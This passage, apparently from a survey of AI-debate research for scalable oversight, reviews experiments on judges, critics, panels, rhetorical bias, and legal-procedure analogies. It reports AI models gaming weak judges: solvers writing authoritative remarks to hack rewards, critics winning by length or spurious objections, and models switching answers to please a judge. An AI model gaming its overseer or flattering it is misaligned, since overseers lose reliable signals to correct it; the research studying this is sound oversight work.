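*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, shows more precisely when an opponent helps a judge who can see everything. One copy of a model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and argued for its own view. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline was an open consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its answer with no critic. Neither copy had to argue against its own view, so consultancy was a fairer comparison here than in the earlier experiments.

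The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The experimenters scored judges by macro-F1, the average of their scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising wrong ones. If 75 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43%, because it never catches a mistake.

The table shows how much this score improved under debate compared with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge checked the problem for itself, in a sample of cases it got right.

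| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks: consultancy | Judge checks: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |

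The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the experimenters gave the judge simpler instructions, so its exact size depends on the wording.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic was present, often just summarising what each side had said. Each pairing met both conditions or neither, so the experiment cannot show whether one alone would be enough.

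In the successful pairings, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the experimenters removed the later speeches, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. A proposed answer and one independent critique worked as well as a full debate and required fewer speeches. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit on the programming problems.

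The two Qwen pairings come closest to testing whether stronger debaters help. Debate added nothing with a 35-billion-parameter model as debater, and at least seven points with a 122-billion-parameter model. But the judge was also larger in the second case, with 35 billion parameters instead of 4 billion, so the improvement could have come from stronger debaters, a stronger judge or both.

### Judges who already have an opinion

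People are more likely to have strong views about vaccines than about an obscure science-fiction story, and an evenly matched debate may do little to change those views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They grouped human judges by whether they held mainstream or sceptical beliefs and gave each group a balanced mix of true and false claims. The AI debaters and consultants could refer to scientific sources that the judges could not see. A second experiment used 184 claims about climate change and only AI judges. Debate did better than consultancy overall.

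In October 2026, Carro and colleagues asked whether debate could correct people's false beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, over three turns of at most 100 words each. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading one debate. The experimenters aimed for about half the judges to start with the correct general belief and half with a false one.

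Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. A third group read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, but this could be due to chance.

The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the groups were small. The percentages imply that about 92 people read a debate and 80 had a consultancy. With so few people, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the final nine-point difference between the groups could also be due to chance. The debate group also started unusually low, so some of its rise may have been a return to the average. The result is encouraging, but weaker than the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues found for people with verified quotes.

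AI judges mostly gained nothing from the same debates. Many of them already knew the facts, so they started with much higher accuracy.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, ended up at about the level of guessing.

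Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 read the same evenly matched arguments in both cases and moved further towards the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, as its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. It is hard to know how much of this is persuasion, because the models were told to keep to a point of view but also to revise it if the reasons were good enough.

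### Do panels of judges help?

The earlier example with 11 jurors showed why a panel of judges helps only when its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested panels of both people and models.

Group votes that combined individual answers were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When confident judges' votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% before and 65.3% after. These are the highest final figures for people in the study, but most of the improvement came from the debate. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time after reading it, so an ordinary vote added about one point and a weighted vote about four. Letting people discuss the case with each other afterwards made no difference.

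A panel of seven AI judges was no better than a panel of three. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did worse when they had to agree on an answer, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. The copies tended to follow the majority. In three-judge panels that did not have to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer changed it 17.7% of the time.

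Panels that mixed different models did better. In seven-judge panels, judges in the minority abandoned a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and a right answer 11.1% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic profiles, so the benefit may not have come only from using different models.

These results support Voudouris's warning about juries with a shared bias. They also suggest that identical copies are riskier as judges than as debaters. Two identical debaters still have to argue for different answers, but nothing stops identical judges from making the same mistake.

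### When one debater uses a rhetorical trick

In the studies so far, both debaters could argue however they liked. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gave only one of them a rhetorical advantage. It used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had found plausible. The human judges had not read the story. Both debaters could see all the evidence and were told not to invent any.

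In most of the 68 debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote the arguments of one side, either the honest or the dishonest one, to exploit a known bias. The rewritten arguments might be longer, use technical jargon, include logical fallacies or keep returning to that side's first impression of the case. Each of the 369 participants read one debate.

The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the judges were otherwise evenly split, this would multiply that side's odds of winning by about 1.4. The data were too limited to show whether any one of the four tricks worked on its own.

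This shows that a small mismatch in rhetoric can change the result even when the opponent has a chance to reply. But the experimenters kept a rewritten debate only if it influenced at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way, so an ordinary attempt at the same tricks might have less effect. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, whereas a real opponent could have pointed out the fallacy or the jargon. Only 30% of participants correctly noticed which side was using a trick, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

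The experiment did not test what happens when both sides use such tricks. Liu and colleagues analysed the experiment with a formula that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever side has the trick, so equal tricks on both sides would cancel out, as equal arguments do in the contest model. But that is an assumption of the formula. If both sides wrote twice as much, for example, the judge might also miss more of the evidence.

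Speaking order seemed to matter even more than the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story. The honest side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may simply have been easier mysteries.

Judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance, even though the facts were hidden from them, as they were in the QuALITY experiments. Hidden information does not seem to be enough for debate to work. The answer to a QuALITY question often depends on a passage that one side can quote, but each side can interpret the clues in a detective story differently. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave an explanation. They may have been better judges, or their stories may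 have had more useful physical evidence.

### Did the truth have an advantage?

When the judge relied on quotes supplied by two equally strong debaters, the one defending the correct answer had a clear advantage, which usually grew as both debaters improved. In the Google DeepMind experiment, that debater also had some advantage when the judge had access to the same information as the debaters. Carro and colleagues found that people's views moved towards the truth on average.

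It is harder to find cases in which the debater arguing for the false answer had the advantage. A fall in accuracy does not show this, because a debate that merely confused the judge would pull accuracy towards 50% from either direction. Reversing about 9% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers at random, for instance, would be enough to lower its accuracy from 85% to 79%. Confusion could also explain why Gemma ended up near 50%, but not why GPT-5.2 became more accurate after starting well above chance.

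The clearest cases of judges moving toward false answers are the panels of identical judges, where correct minorities gave in more often than wrong ones, and the AI judges whose false beliefs became stronger. In both cases, the problem was a weakness in the judges, not how evenly the debaters were matched.

Some evidence from outside debate suggests that true claims may lose some of their advantage over false ones as AI becomes more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a single AI tried to change people's minds. When people were unsure, it was equally persuasive for true and false claims. False claims did worse only when people were already confident in the truth. True claims also had a smaller advantage when the persuader was an AI than when it was a human. Because nobody argued the other side, this fits the earlier finding that better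 consultants make judges less accurate, but it does not show that the same would happen with two debaters.

### Testing the three positions

The table lists the experiments in which both debaters became stronger but remained about equal.

| Experiment | How the debaters got stronger | Did the judge see all the material? | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people replaced GPT-4 | No | 78% to 84%, possibly chance |
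| Khan and colleagues | Better models, more drafts | No | Rose |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Better models | No | Rose modestly |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | Better models | Yes | Little change |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Training | No | Rose by 4 points |
| Reedi and colleagues | Better instructions | No | Rose |

The evidence favors the first position, that matched opponents reveal the truth, when the judge needs quotes from a hidden text. But nobody has shown that accuracy approaches 100% as both debaters improve. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, AI judges who read a debate were right only 76% of the time, while an AI judge who could read the story scored about 92%.

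The second position, that matched opponents mostly cancel out, fits the only experiment in the table in which nothing was hidden from the judge. It also predicts that a trick available to only one side will help that side whether or not it is right, as Liu and colleagues found. But it cannot explain why the truthful side's advantage grew with the debaters' skill in the hidden-text experiments, unless better debaters also show the judge more of the evidence. Debaters quoted more after training, which suggests that they do.

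The third position, that the judge and the question matter more, explains the widest range of results. The same debaters made GPT-3.5 a better judge and Gemma 7B a worse one. Debate helped more when the answer was in a hidden text than when it depended on reasoning. In the programming and puzzle experiment, debate helped only when the judge checked what the critic had said. These results roughly match the position's predictions. But the debaters still matter, since a critic who knows no more than the judge has nothing to add.

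### What these designs mix together

Only one experiment in the table raised the level of both debaters while the judge could see everything, and its strongest debater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. Newer experiments use much stronger debaters, but they either keep the debaters the same or change the judge along with them. There is therefore still little evidence on whether two of today's best models would help a judge more than two weaker ones on a long chain of reasoning.

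Making the debaters stronger while keeping the same judge also widens the gap between the debaters and the judge. If accuracy rises, the judge may be benefiting from better arguments or from having more to learn from the debaters. If accuracy doesn't change, the arguments may have cancelled each other out, or they may have improved beyond what the judge could follow. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the judge and the debaters separately. Khan and colleagues tested several AI judges on their debates, and the stronger judges were more accurate at every level of debater, but only on the hidden-text task.

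The models' ordinary training may also have helped the honest side. Developers train chat models to be honest, so the models have had less practice defending wrong answers. GPT-4 was bad at lying in 2023, when debate with it was no better than consultancy. The honest side might have a smaller advantage if two equally strong models were as good at lying as at telling the truth. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* suggests testing this by repeating the experiments with models trained to be helpful but not honest.

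## Do AI debaters stay evenly matched, and what does the contest cost?

Two copies of one model have the same general skill, but one may argue better on a particular question. If honesty training has made the model worse at defending claims it rejects, the copy defending the model's own answer has an advantage. Speaking order and role can also favour one copy, and once training begins, debaters may improve faster in one role than in the other.

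### Arguing for what the model already believes

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) argue more persuasively for answers they believe. They asked each model 300 moral or contested questions several times, with rewordings, and kept the 145 on which every model gave a stable answer. They treated that answer as the model's belief. The models then debated each other for three rounds, taking both sides of each question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. All four models were more persuasive when they defended the answer they had already given.

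Carro and colleagues see this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But their questions had no correct answers, and an advantage for the side the debaters believe helps a judge find the truth only when that belief is true. Suppose a judge is otherwise undecided, and the side the debaters believe wins 60% of debates. If the model's belief is right on 80 of 100 questions, the judge is right on 56. If it is right on only 30, perhaps because the questions involve a popular misconception, the judge is right on 46, which is worse than chance. Two copies of a model hold the same belief, so neither can offset the other's bias.

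The judge may also have caused part of the effect. When both sides spoke simultaneously, Haiku chose the same answer to a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating, and the experimenters think its own opinions strongly influenced the verdicts. If Haiku agreed with the debaters on most questions, the side they believed would win more often even if its arguments were no better. In another of their tests, which fits this explanation, GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model without being told which one the model believed, and it rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant.

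Letting debaters choose their answers creates a different problem. When the experimenters described a judge whose opinions conflicted with a model's belief, the model often switched to the answer that judge would like. Two copies of a model that choose freely, as in the 2018 proposal, might therefore both defend the answer the judge would like.

Assigning opposite answers to two copies of a model keeps them from choosing the same one, but their positions may still converge during the debate. In a 2026 experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, Carro and colleagues told each debater to keep to one coherent line of argument because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise end up expressing the same position in different words.

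### Speaking order and roles

The 2025 experiment also compared simultaneous speeches with speeches in turn. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker can answer the first speaker's latest argument and also speaks last. In the detective-story debates, the honest side did better when it spoke first, so the direction of the bias may depend on the judge or the material. Simultaneous speeches remove the advantage of replying last, and showing the judge each debate in both orders evens out any preference for the first or second speech on the page.

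One side may have an advantage even when both debaters give their speeches simultaneously. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between ten models on six policy motions. They had reworded the motions to give each side an explicit burden of proof, but the side opposing the motion still won about 70% of the time. That figure is rough, because the AI judges often disagreed with each other and sometimes reversed themselves on the same debate.

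Other designs deliberately give the two copies different jobs, like the proposer and critic in the programming and puzzle experiment. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. For training, reducing wrong acceptances is more useful than reducing wrong rejections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

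A critic copied from the proposer is likely to share some of its blind spots. If the proposer gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and an honest critic would make the same mistake on 12 of them, the critic can expose at most eight. The gains above came from critics of this kind, so they already include the effect of shared blind spots.

### What happens when strengths differ

The 2025 experiment on beliefs also shows how much a mismatch between debaters can matter. Overall, o3 won more than 70% of its debates, and it won 76% of those against Gemini 2.0 Flash when they spoke in turn. Because the models took both sides of each question, this advantage came from the debater rather than the answer it defended.

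The experiment could not measure accuracy, but the contest formula gives a rough estimate of how much a mismatch reduces it. Winning 76% of evenly balanced debates means that o3's skill multiplies its odds of winning by about 3.2. If the truthful side would win 70% of debates between equals, this advantage would raise its win rate to 88% when the stronger model defended the truth and lower it to 42% when the weaker one did. If the two cases were equally common, the judge would be right 65% of the time instead of 70%. This average loss is modest, but it comes entirely from questions where the weaker model has the right answer.

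A better-known set of measurements, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), concerns the skill gap between the debaters and the judge rather than between the two debaters. The paper models oversight as a game between a "Houdini", which tries to escape supervision, and a "Guard", which tries to stop it. In its debate game, the judge is the Guard and a single model is the Houdini. That model plays both debaters, so they are always equal.

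Engels and colleagues tested 13 models on four small sets of questions and compared success in debate with each model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Judges with higher ratings did better on three of the four sets, but stronger debaters made little difference to the judge's success. The researchers expected this because the two debaters oppose each other, and the contest model also predicts it when both advocates improve together. In these data, the harm from a wide gap between debaters and judge came from the judge's weakness rather than the debaters' strength.

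They then used the fitted curves to estimate what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which supervised a stronger one still, and so on. Success tended to fall as the total gap grew. At a gap of 400 points, where people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time, the best chain succeeded in an estimated 51.7% of debates, hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The estimated rates for the other three games were lower, between 9.4% and 13.5%, but a random player almost never wins those games. The models they tested were at most 274 points apart, so the estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations.

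### Training a solver and a critic together

These experiments used finished models. Training could make the debaters less evenly matched, since a small advantage in one role can grow over thousands of rounds. Training also gives the debaters time to learn the judge's weaknesses.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at the level of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another model. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

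The experimenters compared three ways of using the judge:

- In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct.
- In a two-turn debate, the same model also played a critic, who read the solution and replied to it.
- In a three-turn debate, the solver could answer the critic before the judge decided.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes were favourable, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. A fourth version of the training used no judge and rewarded the model for matching the known answer, which gave a rough upper limit on what training could achieve.

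| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained two points over the baseline, closing about 45% of the distance to the upper limit. The gain is small, and the statistical test behind it overstates its certainty because it counts repeated attempts at one problem as independent. After the peak, the baseline judge gave higher and higher rewards while the solutions got worse. The solver learned to write authoritative remarks aimed at the judge, and the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic present, the judge continued to tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key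 cannot tell when to stop training.

The two roles did not stay evenly matched, even though they shared the same weights. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, although this prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. They think that without some such limit, debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge. In a similar experiment by another group, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

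Keeping the critic from learning also failed. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, debate did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse, probably because the solver kept improving while the critic did not. Together with the trials without a word limit, these runs are direct evidence that balance matters in training, but the experimenters report few details of either.

A second solution did not work as a substitute for a critic. When the judge chose the better of two attempts at the same problem, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline. Arnesen and colleagues had found that most of debate's benefit came from showing the judge a case for each answer. In the mathematics experiment, though, both attempts could be wrong, and neither pointed out a flaw in the other.

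### The weakened judge

The experimenters then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it depend much more on what the debaters told it. Debate with a rebuttal protected this judge best, followed by debate without one and then the baseline. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a solver almost as accurate as the one the normal judge had trained without a rebuttal. The rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

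The debates themselves were less impressive, since the critic often misrepresented the solver's work and the solver answered with accusations and emphatic formatting. Even so, the rebuttal turned the judge's attention back to the mathematics. An extra round therefore seems worth adding only when the judge could not have reached a sound decision without it.

### Why accuracy stopped rising

Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. The win rate can stay stable even when both sides are improving, so Kenton and colleagues also set solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver seemed to improve for the first 40% of training, but the critic only for the first 25%. They found no sign that the two were cycling through strategies in response to each other.

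They then tested whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability. They froze the solver and used the known answers to train the critic with two different rewards. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from it, or it may have changed its verdicts too rarely. In either case, learning to convince this judge of the truth was much harder for the critic than learning to recognise it, and a better match between the debaters would not change that.

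The critic's reward affected its behavior much more than its instructions did. The default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely conceded, because it earned nothing when the solver won. Instructions to give wrong answers also lost their effect on the solver, which reached about the same peak accuracy as before. A model that has learned a habit of deception might be harder to correct than one that was only given bad instructions.

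### How fast a model learns to exploit its judge

A critic slowed the judge's decline in these experiments, but the rate of decline without a critic must depend on something else, perhaps the gap in ability between the model and its judge or the quality of the judge alone.

Wang tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) by training two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. Each run used one of eight frozen judges, which were given the solution but not the correct answer. There were no critics or debates. Across the 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points, yet the judge accepted more answers during training in every combination where acceptance was recorded. With one of the weakest judges, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while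 the judge came to accept nearly everything it wrote.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up accepting fewer wrong answers (correlation −0.69). Size was a poor predictor of exploitation among judges from different developers. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one was eventually persuaded by the smaller model to accept 37% of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, another 67% and a third 85%.

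To study how quickly judges began accepting wrong answers, Wang chose pairs of runs in advance. In one run, a 3-billion-parameter judge assessed the smaller model, and in the other, a 7-billion-parameter judge assessed the larger one. The first judge had the bigger lead over the model it was judging, so if the size of the lead determined the speed, that judge should have taken at least as long to start accepting wrong answers. Instead, after about 26 training steps, it was accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, while the other judge took 90 steps to reach that point. A second pair gave the same result.

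This suggests that a judge's ability matters more than its lead over the models it assesses, but 12 combinations are too few to rule out an effect of the lead. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as those models, whereas scalable oversight mainly concerns weaker judges. The mathematics debates do suggest that ability matters for a weakened judge, since the debaters learned to exploit it faster during training.

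### From legal fees to computing time

In the contest model, litigants overspend because each one decides how much material to produce. A designer of AI debates fixes the number of rounds and the length of each speech, so neither debater can overwhelm the other with volume, but effort is still wasted in other ways.

In the Google DeepMind experiment, letting both debaters choose the best of four drafts did not make the judge significantly more accurate, so the work of writing the other three was probably wasted.

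Training takes more resources. With a critic, Kenton and colleagues needed more training steps to reach the best accuracy. They had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Separate weights for the two roles would have kept them from interfering with each other but doubled the memory needed. The judge also has more to read. With eight votes per solution, a 100-word critique adds 800 words, or 800 million words over a million solutions. Kenton and colleagues do not report the total extra computing, so the amount needed for each additional point of accuracy is not yet known.

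Training also builds persuasive skill. If both copies become better at swaying the judge without telling it anything more, their gains cancel out in the debate, as they do in the contest model when argument becomes more decisive. But unlike money spent on a legal fee, the skill remains afterwards, and the AI may use it on people who have no opponent to warn them.

The comparison with litigation fails in several ways, most importantly because a single developer pays for both debaters. Two litigants can get stuck overspending because each is afraid to cut back alone. A developer can cut both budgets at once, so overspending on AI debate is a mistake in the design.

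The developer can also spread the cost of training over every later use of the model. Some of the effort has value outside the contest, as when the solver in the mathematics experiment became better at mathematics. Rent dissipation has no clear meaning here because there is no obvious prize to measure the spending against. A debater's reward is a number in a training program, and the value of a correct verdict goes to the developer and the people who use the model.

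On the other hand, AI debaters pose a danger that most litigants do not. A model in training can rehearse thousands of times before a judge that never changes, which a person with one lawsuit cannot do. Companies that are often in court have a mild version of this advantage.

### When both debaters expect to win

The analogy with litigation is much closer if each side has its own AI advocate and its own budget, as a tenant and a landlord might. Each advocate then has to assess whether the case is worth fighting, and current models may be bad at this.

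In the policy debates, Prasad and Nguyen asked each model after every speech to state privately how likely it was to win. The two estimates in a debate should add up to about 100%, for an average of 50%. The actual average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% by the end, even though each model had read its opponent's arguments. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished at least 75% sure of winning. When the experimenters told models that their opponent was an equally capable copy, the average estimate still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average began at 50% and rose to 57.1%.

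Prasad and Nguyen did not measure spending, but the contest model shows how such overconfidence could affect it. Suppose that a claimant and a defendant are fighting over $1 million, that neither has the better case, and that α = 1. If both know this, each expects to spend $250,000 on a contest. To avoid it, the claimant would accept anything above $250,000, and the defendant would pay up to $750,000. Any settlement between those amounts would leave both better off and save the $500,000 they would have spent together.

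Now suppose that each side puts its own chance at q and assumes that the opponent agrees. Each expects to spend q(1 − q) million dollars. The claimant then expects to gain q² million from fighting, and the defendant expects to lose 1 − q² million. A settlement can satisfy both only if

q² ≤ 1 − q²

which means that q can be no higher than about 71%. At the models' average of 72.9%, the claimant would want at least $531,000 and the defendant would offer at most $469,000. They would fight, and together they would spend about $395,000.

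In this model, overconfidence makes each side spend less than the $250,000 it would spend in a contest it knew to be even, because it thinks the case is lopsided in its favour. The extra cost comes from disputes that should have settled. Two copies of a model would start the debate 64.1% confident of winning, below the 71% limit, but would pass that limit by the end, so a settlement offer might succeed early in the debate but would fail later.

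Human debaters are overconfident too. An earlier study of American college debaters, which Prasad and Nguyen cite, found that they put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did. When instructed to consider why their opponent could win, the models raised their confidence by only about three points over the debate, compared with ten or eleven without that instruction.

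## Can a more active judge get the same accuracy for less?

In much of continental Europe, a civil trial is a series of hearings rather than a single event. After each one, the judge can tell the parties which questions are still open, so they don't pay to prove something that no longer matters. In a common-law case, the court may refuse evidence that lawyers did not disclose before the trial, so they gather everything beforehand, and much of it goes unused. A judge who directs the search may therefore save the parties money. Another option is to have the advocates work together towards an answer instead of competing. Either change could also remove whatever the judge was learning from their rivalry.

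### What the parties save

Parisi gives the judge's own findings a weight, I, between 0 and 1, and lets the parties' efforts decide the rest. If R is the amount at stake in the parties' contest, the plaintiff's award is

I × (award supported by the judge's inquiry) + (1 − I) × R × (plaintiff's share of total effort)

The second part is Tullock's contest with a smaller prize, so the parties together spend half of that prize, or (1 − I) × R/2. With R at $1 million, they spend $500,000 if the judge doesn't search, $250,000 if I is 0.5, and nothing if I is 1.

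In this part of the model, matched parties split the contested amount equally, whoever is right. Suppose the plaintiff deserves $700,000 and the judge's inquiry would find exactly that. The award is $500,000 with a passive judge, $600,000 when I is 0.5 and $700,000 when I is 1. The active judge is cheaper and more accurate, but only because the advocates contribute nothing useful under this formula.

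Parisi therefore adds a separate benefit from accurate decisions, which grows with the efforts of the parties and the judge. These efforts reinforce each other, since a judge's inquiry may confirm a true document or expose a false one. The best procedure is then usually a mixture of party-led and judge-led inquiry. But Parisi assumes the general shape of the benefit from accuracy without estimating its size, so the model cannot be used to predict how much accuracy a court would lose by relying on its own inquiry.

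Other economists disagree about which procedure is cheaper. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains find that a given level of justice always costs society less under the adversarial rule. They still see a possible advantage in the inquisitorial rule, because the state controls all the spending on investigation, whereas adversarial spending depends mainly on what each person can afford.

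A judge can also save money by choosing whom to hear. Emons and Fluet conclude in *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs* that a cost-conscious judge should hear both parties when testifying is cheap, one when it costs more, and neither when it is very expensive. In the earlier example about damages, a party testifying alone spends £500 on exaggeration, but when both testify, each spends £125. If appearing in court costs £100 per party, hearing both costs £450 in total and hearing one costs £600. If appearing costs £2,000 per party, hearing both costs £4,250 and hearing one costs £2,500. A judge who knows how much to discount the testimony reaches the right award in all four cases.

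### Why opposed parties can beat an equally well-informed judge

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who investigates with one who listens to two opposed parties. The listener does better, even if the investigator is on average as well informed as the parties. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Suppose a customer and a company are equally likely to be in the right. Anyone who finds proof can show it, but nobody can forge it. An arbitrator who investigates finds proof in 60 of 100 disputes and tosses a coin in the other 40, so she decides 80 correctly on average.

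Now suppose the parties do the searching. The company finds the proof 90% of the time and the customer 30% of the time, which also averages 60%. Each party shows only proof that helps its own side.

1. The company is right in 50 disputes and proves it in 45 of them.
2. The customer is right in the other 50 and proves it in 15.
3. In the remaining 40 disputes, nobody shows any proof. The company is right in only 5 of these and the customer in 35.
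4. The arbitrator therefore decides for the customer whenever there is no proof.

This arbitrator is right in 45 + 15 + 35 = 95 disputes. Deciding for the customer when there is no proof puts the burden of proof on the company, which would probably have had evidence if it were right. An arbitrator who searches alone and finds nothing learns nothing about who is right, because the search is equally likely to fail either way.

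The arbitrator has to know which party is better informed. Putting the burden of proof on the customer instead would reduce correct decisions to 65. If each party finds proof 60% of the time, silence is not evidence for either side, and the arbitrator is right in 80 disputes, the same as when investigating alone. In this version, an even match is the only case in which opposed parties have no advantage over an equally well-informed judge.

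Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns to a party's information. In the example, if the customer finds proof 60% of the time, raising the company's rate from 30% to 60% does not help the arbitrator, but raising it from 60% to 90% increases accuracy from 80% to 95%. An arbitrator's own information has constant returns, with every extra ten points in the chance of finding proof adding five points of accuracy.

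The comparison can go the other way when the evidence is a range of estimates. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial judge who sees the most favourable piece of evidence from each side and an inquisitorial judge who averages a neutral sample. Neither is more accurate in every case. If experts' estimates of some damage are spread evenly between two limits, the midpoint between the highest and lowest is usually more accurate than the average, which favours the adversarial judge. If most estimates cluster together and a few are far off, the average is better, because each party will show the adversarial judge one of the outliers.

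### Who suspects the hidden fact

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues ran an experiment in 2000 in which one party, "Mr Wrong", deserved to lose and privately knew a fact that would discredit his case. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022), in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*, summarise the results. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the facts and a referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the investigation and treated the parties as witnesses.

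When only Mr Wrong knew about the fact, the inquisitorial version brought out more of the truth and led to more accurate decisions. When his opponent had a clue about it, the adversarial version did better on both. This makes sense, since an opponent may not know what to ask about unless he already suspects something.

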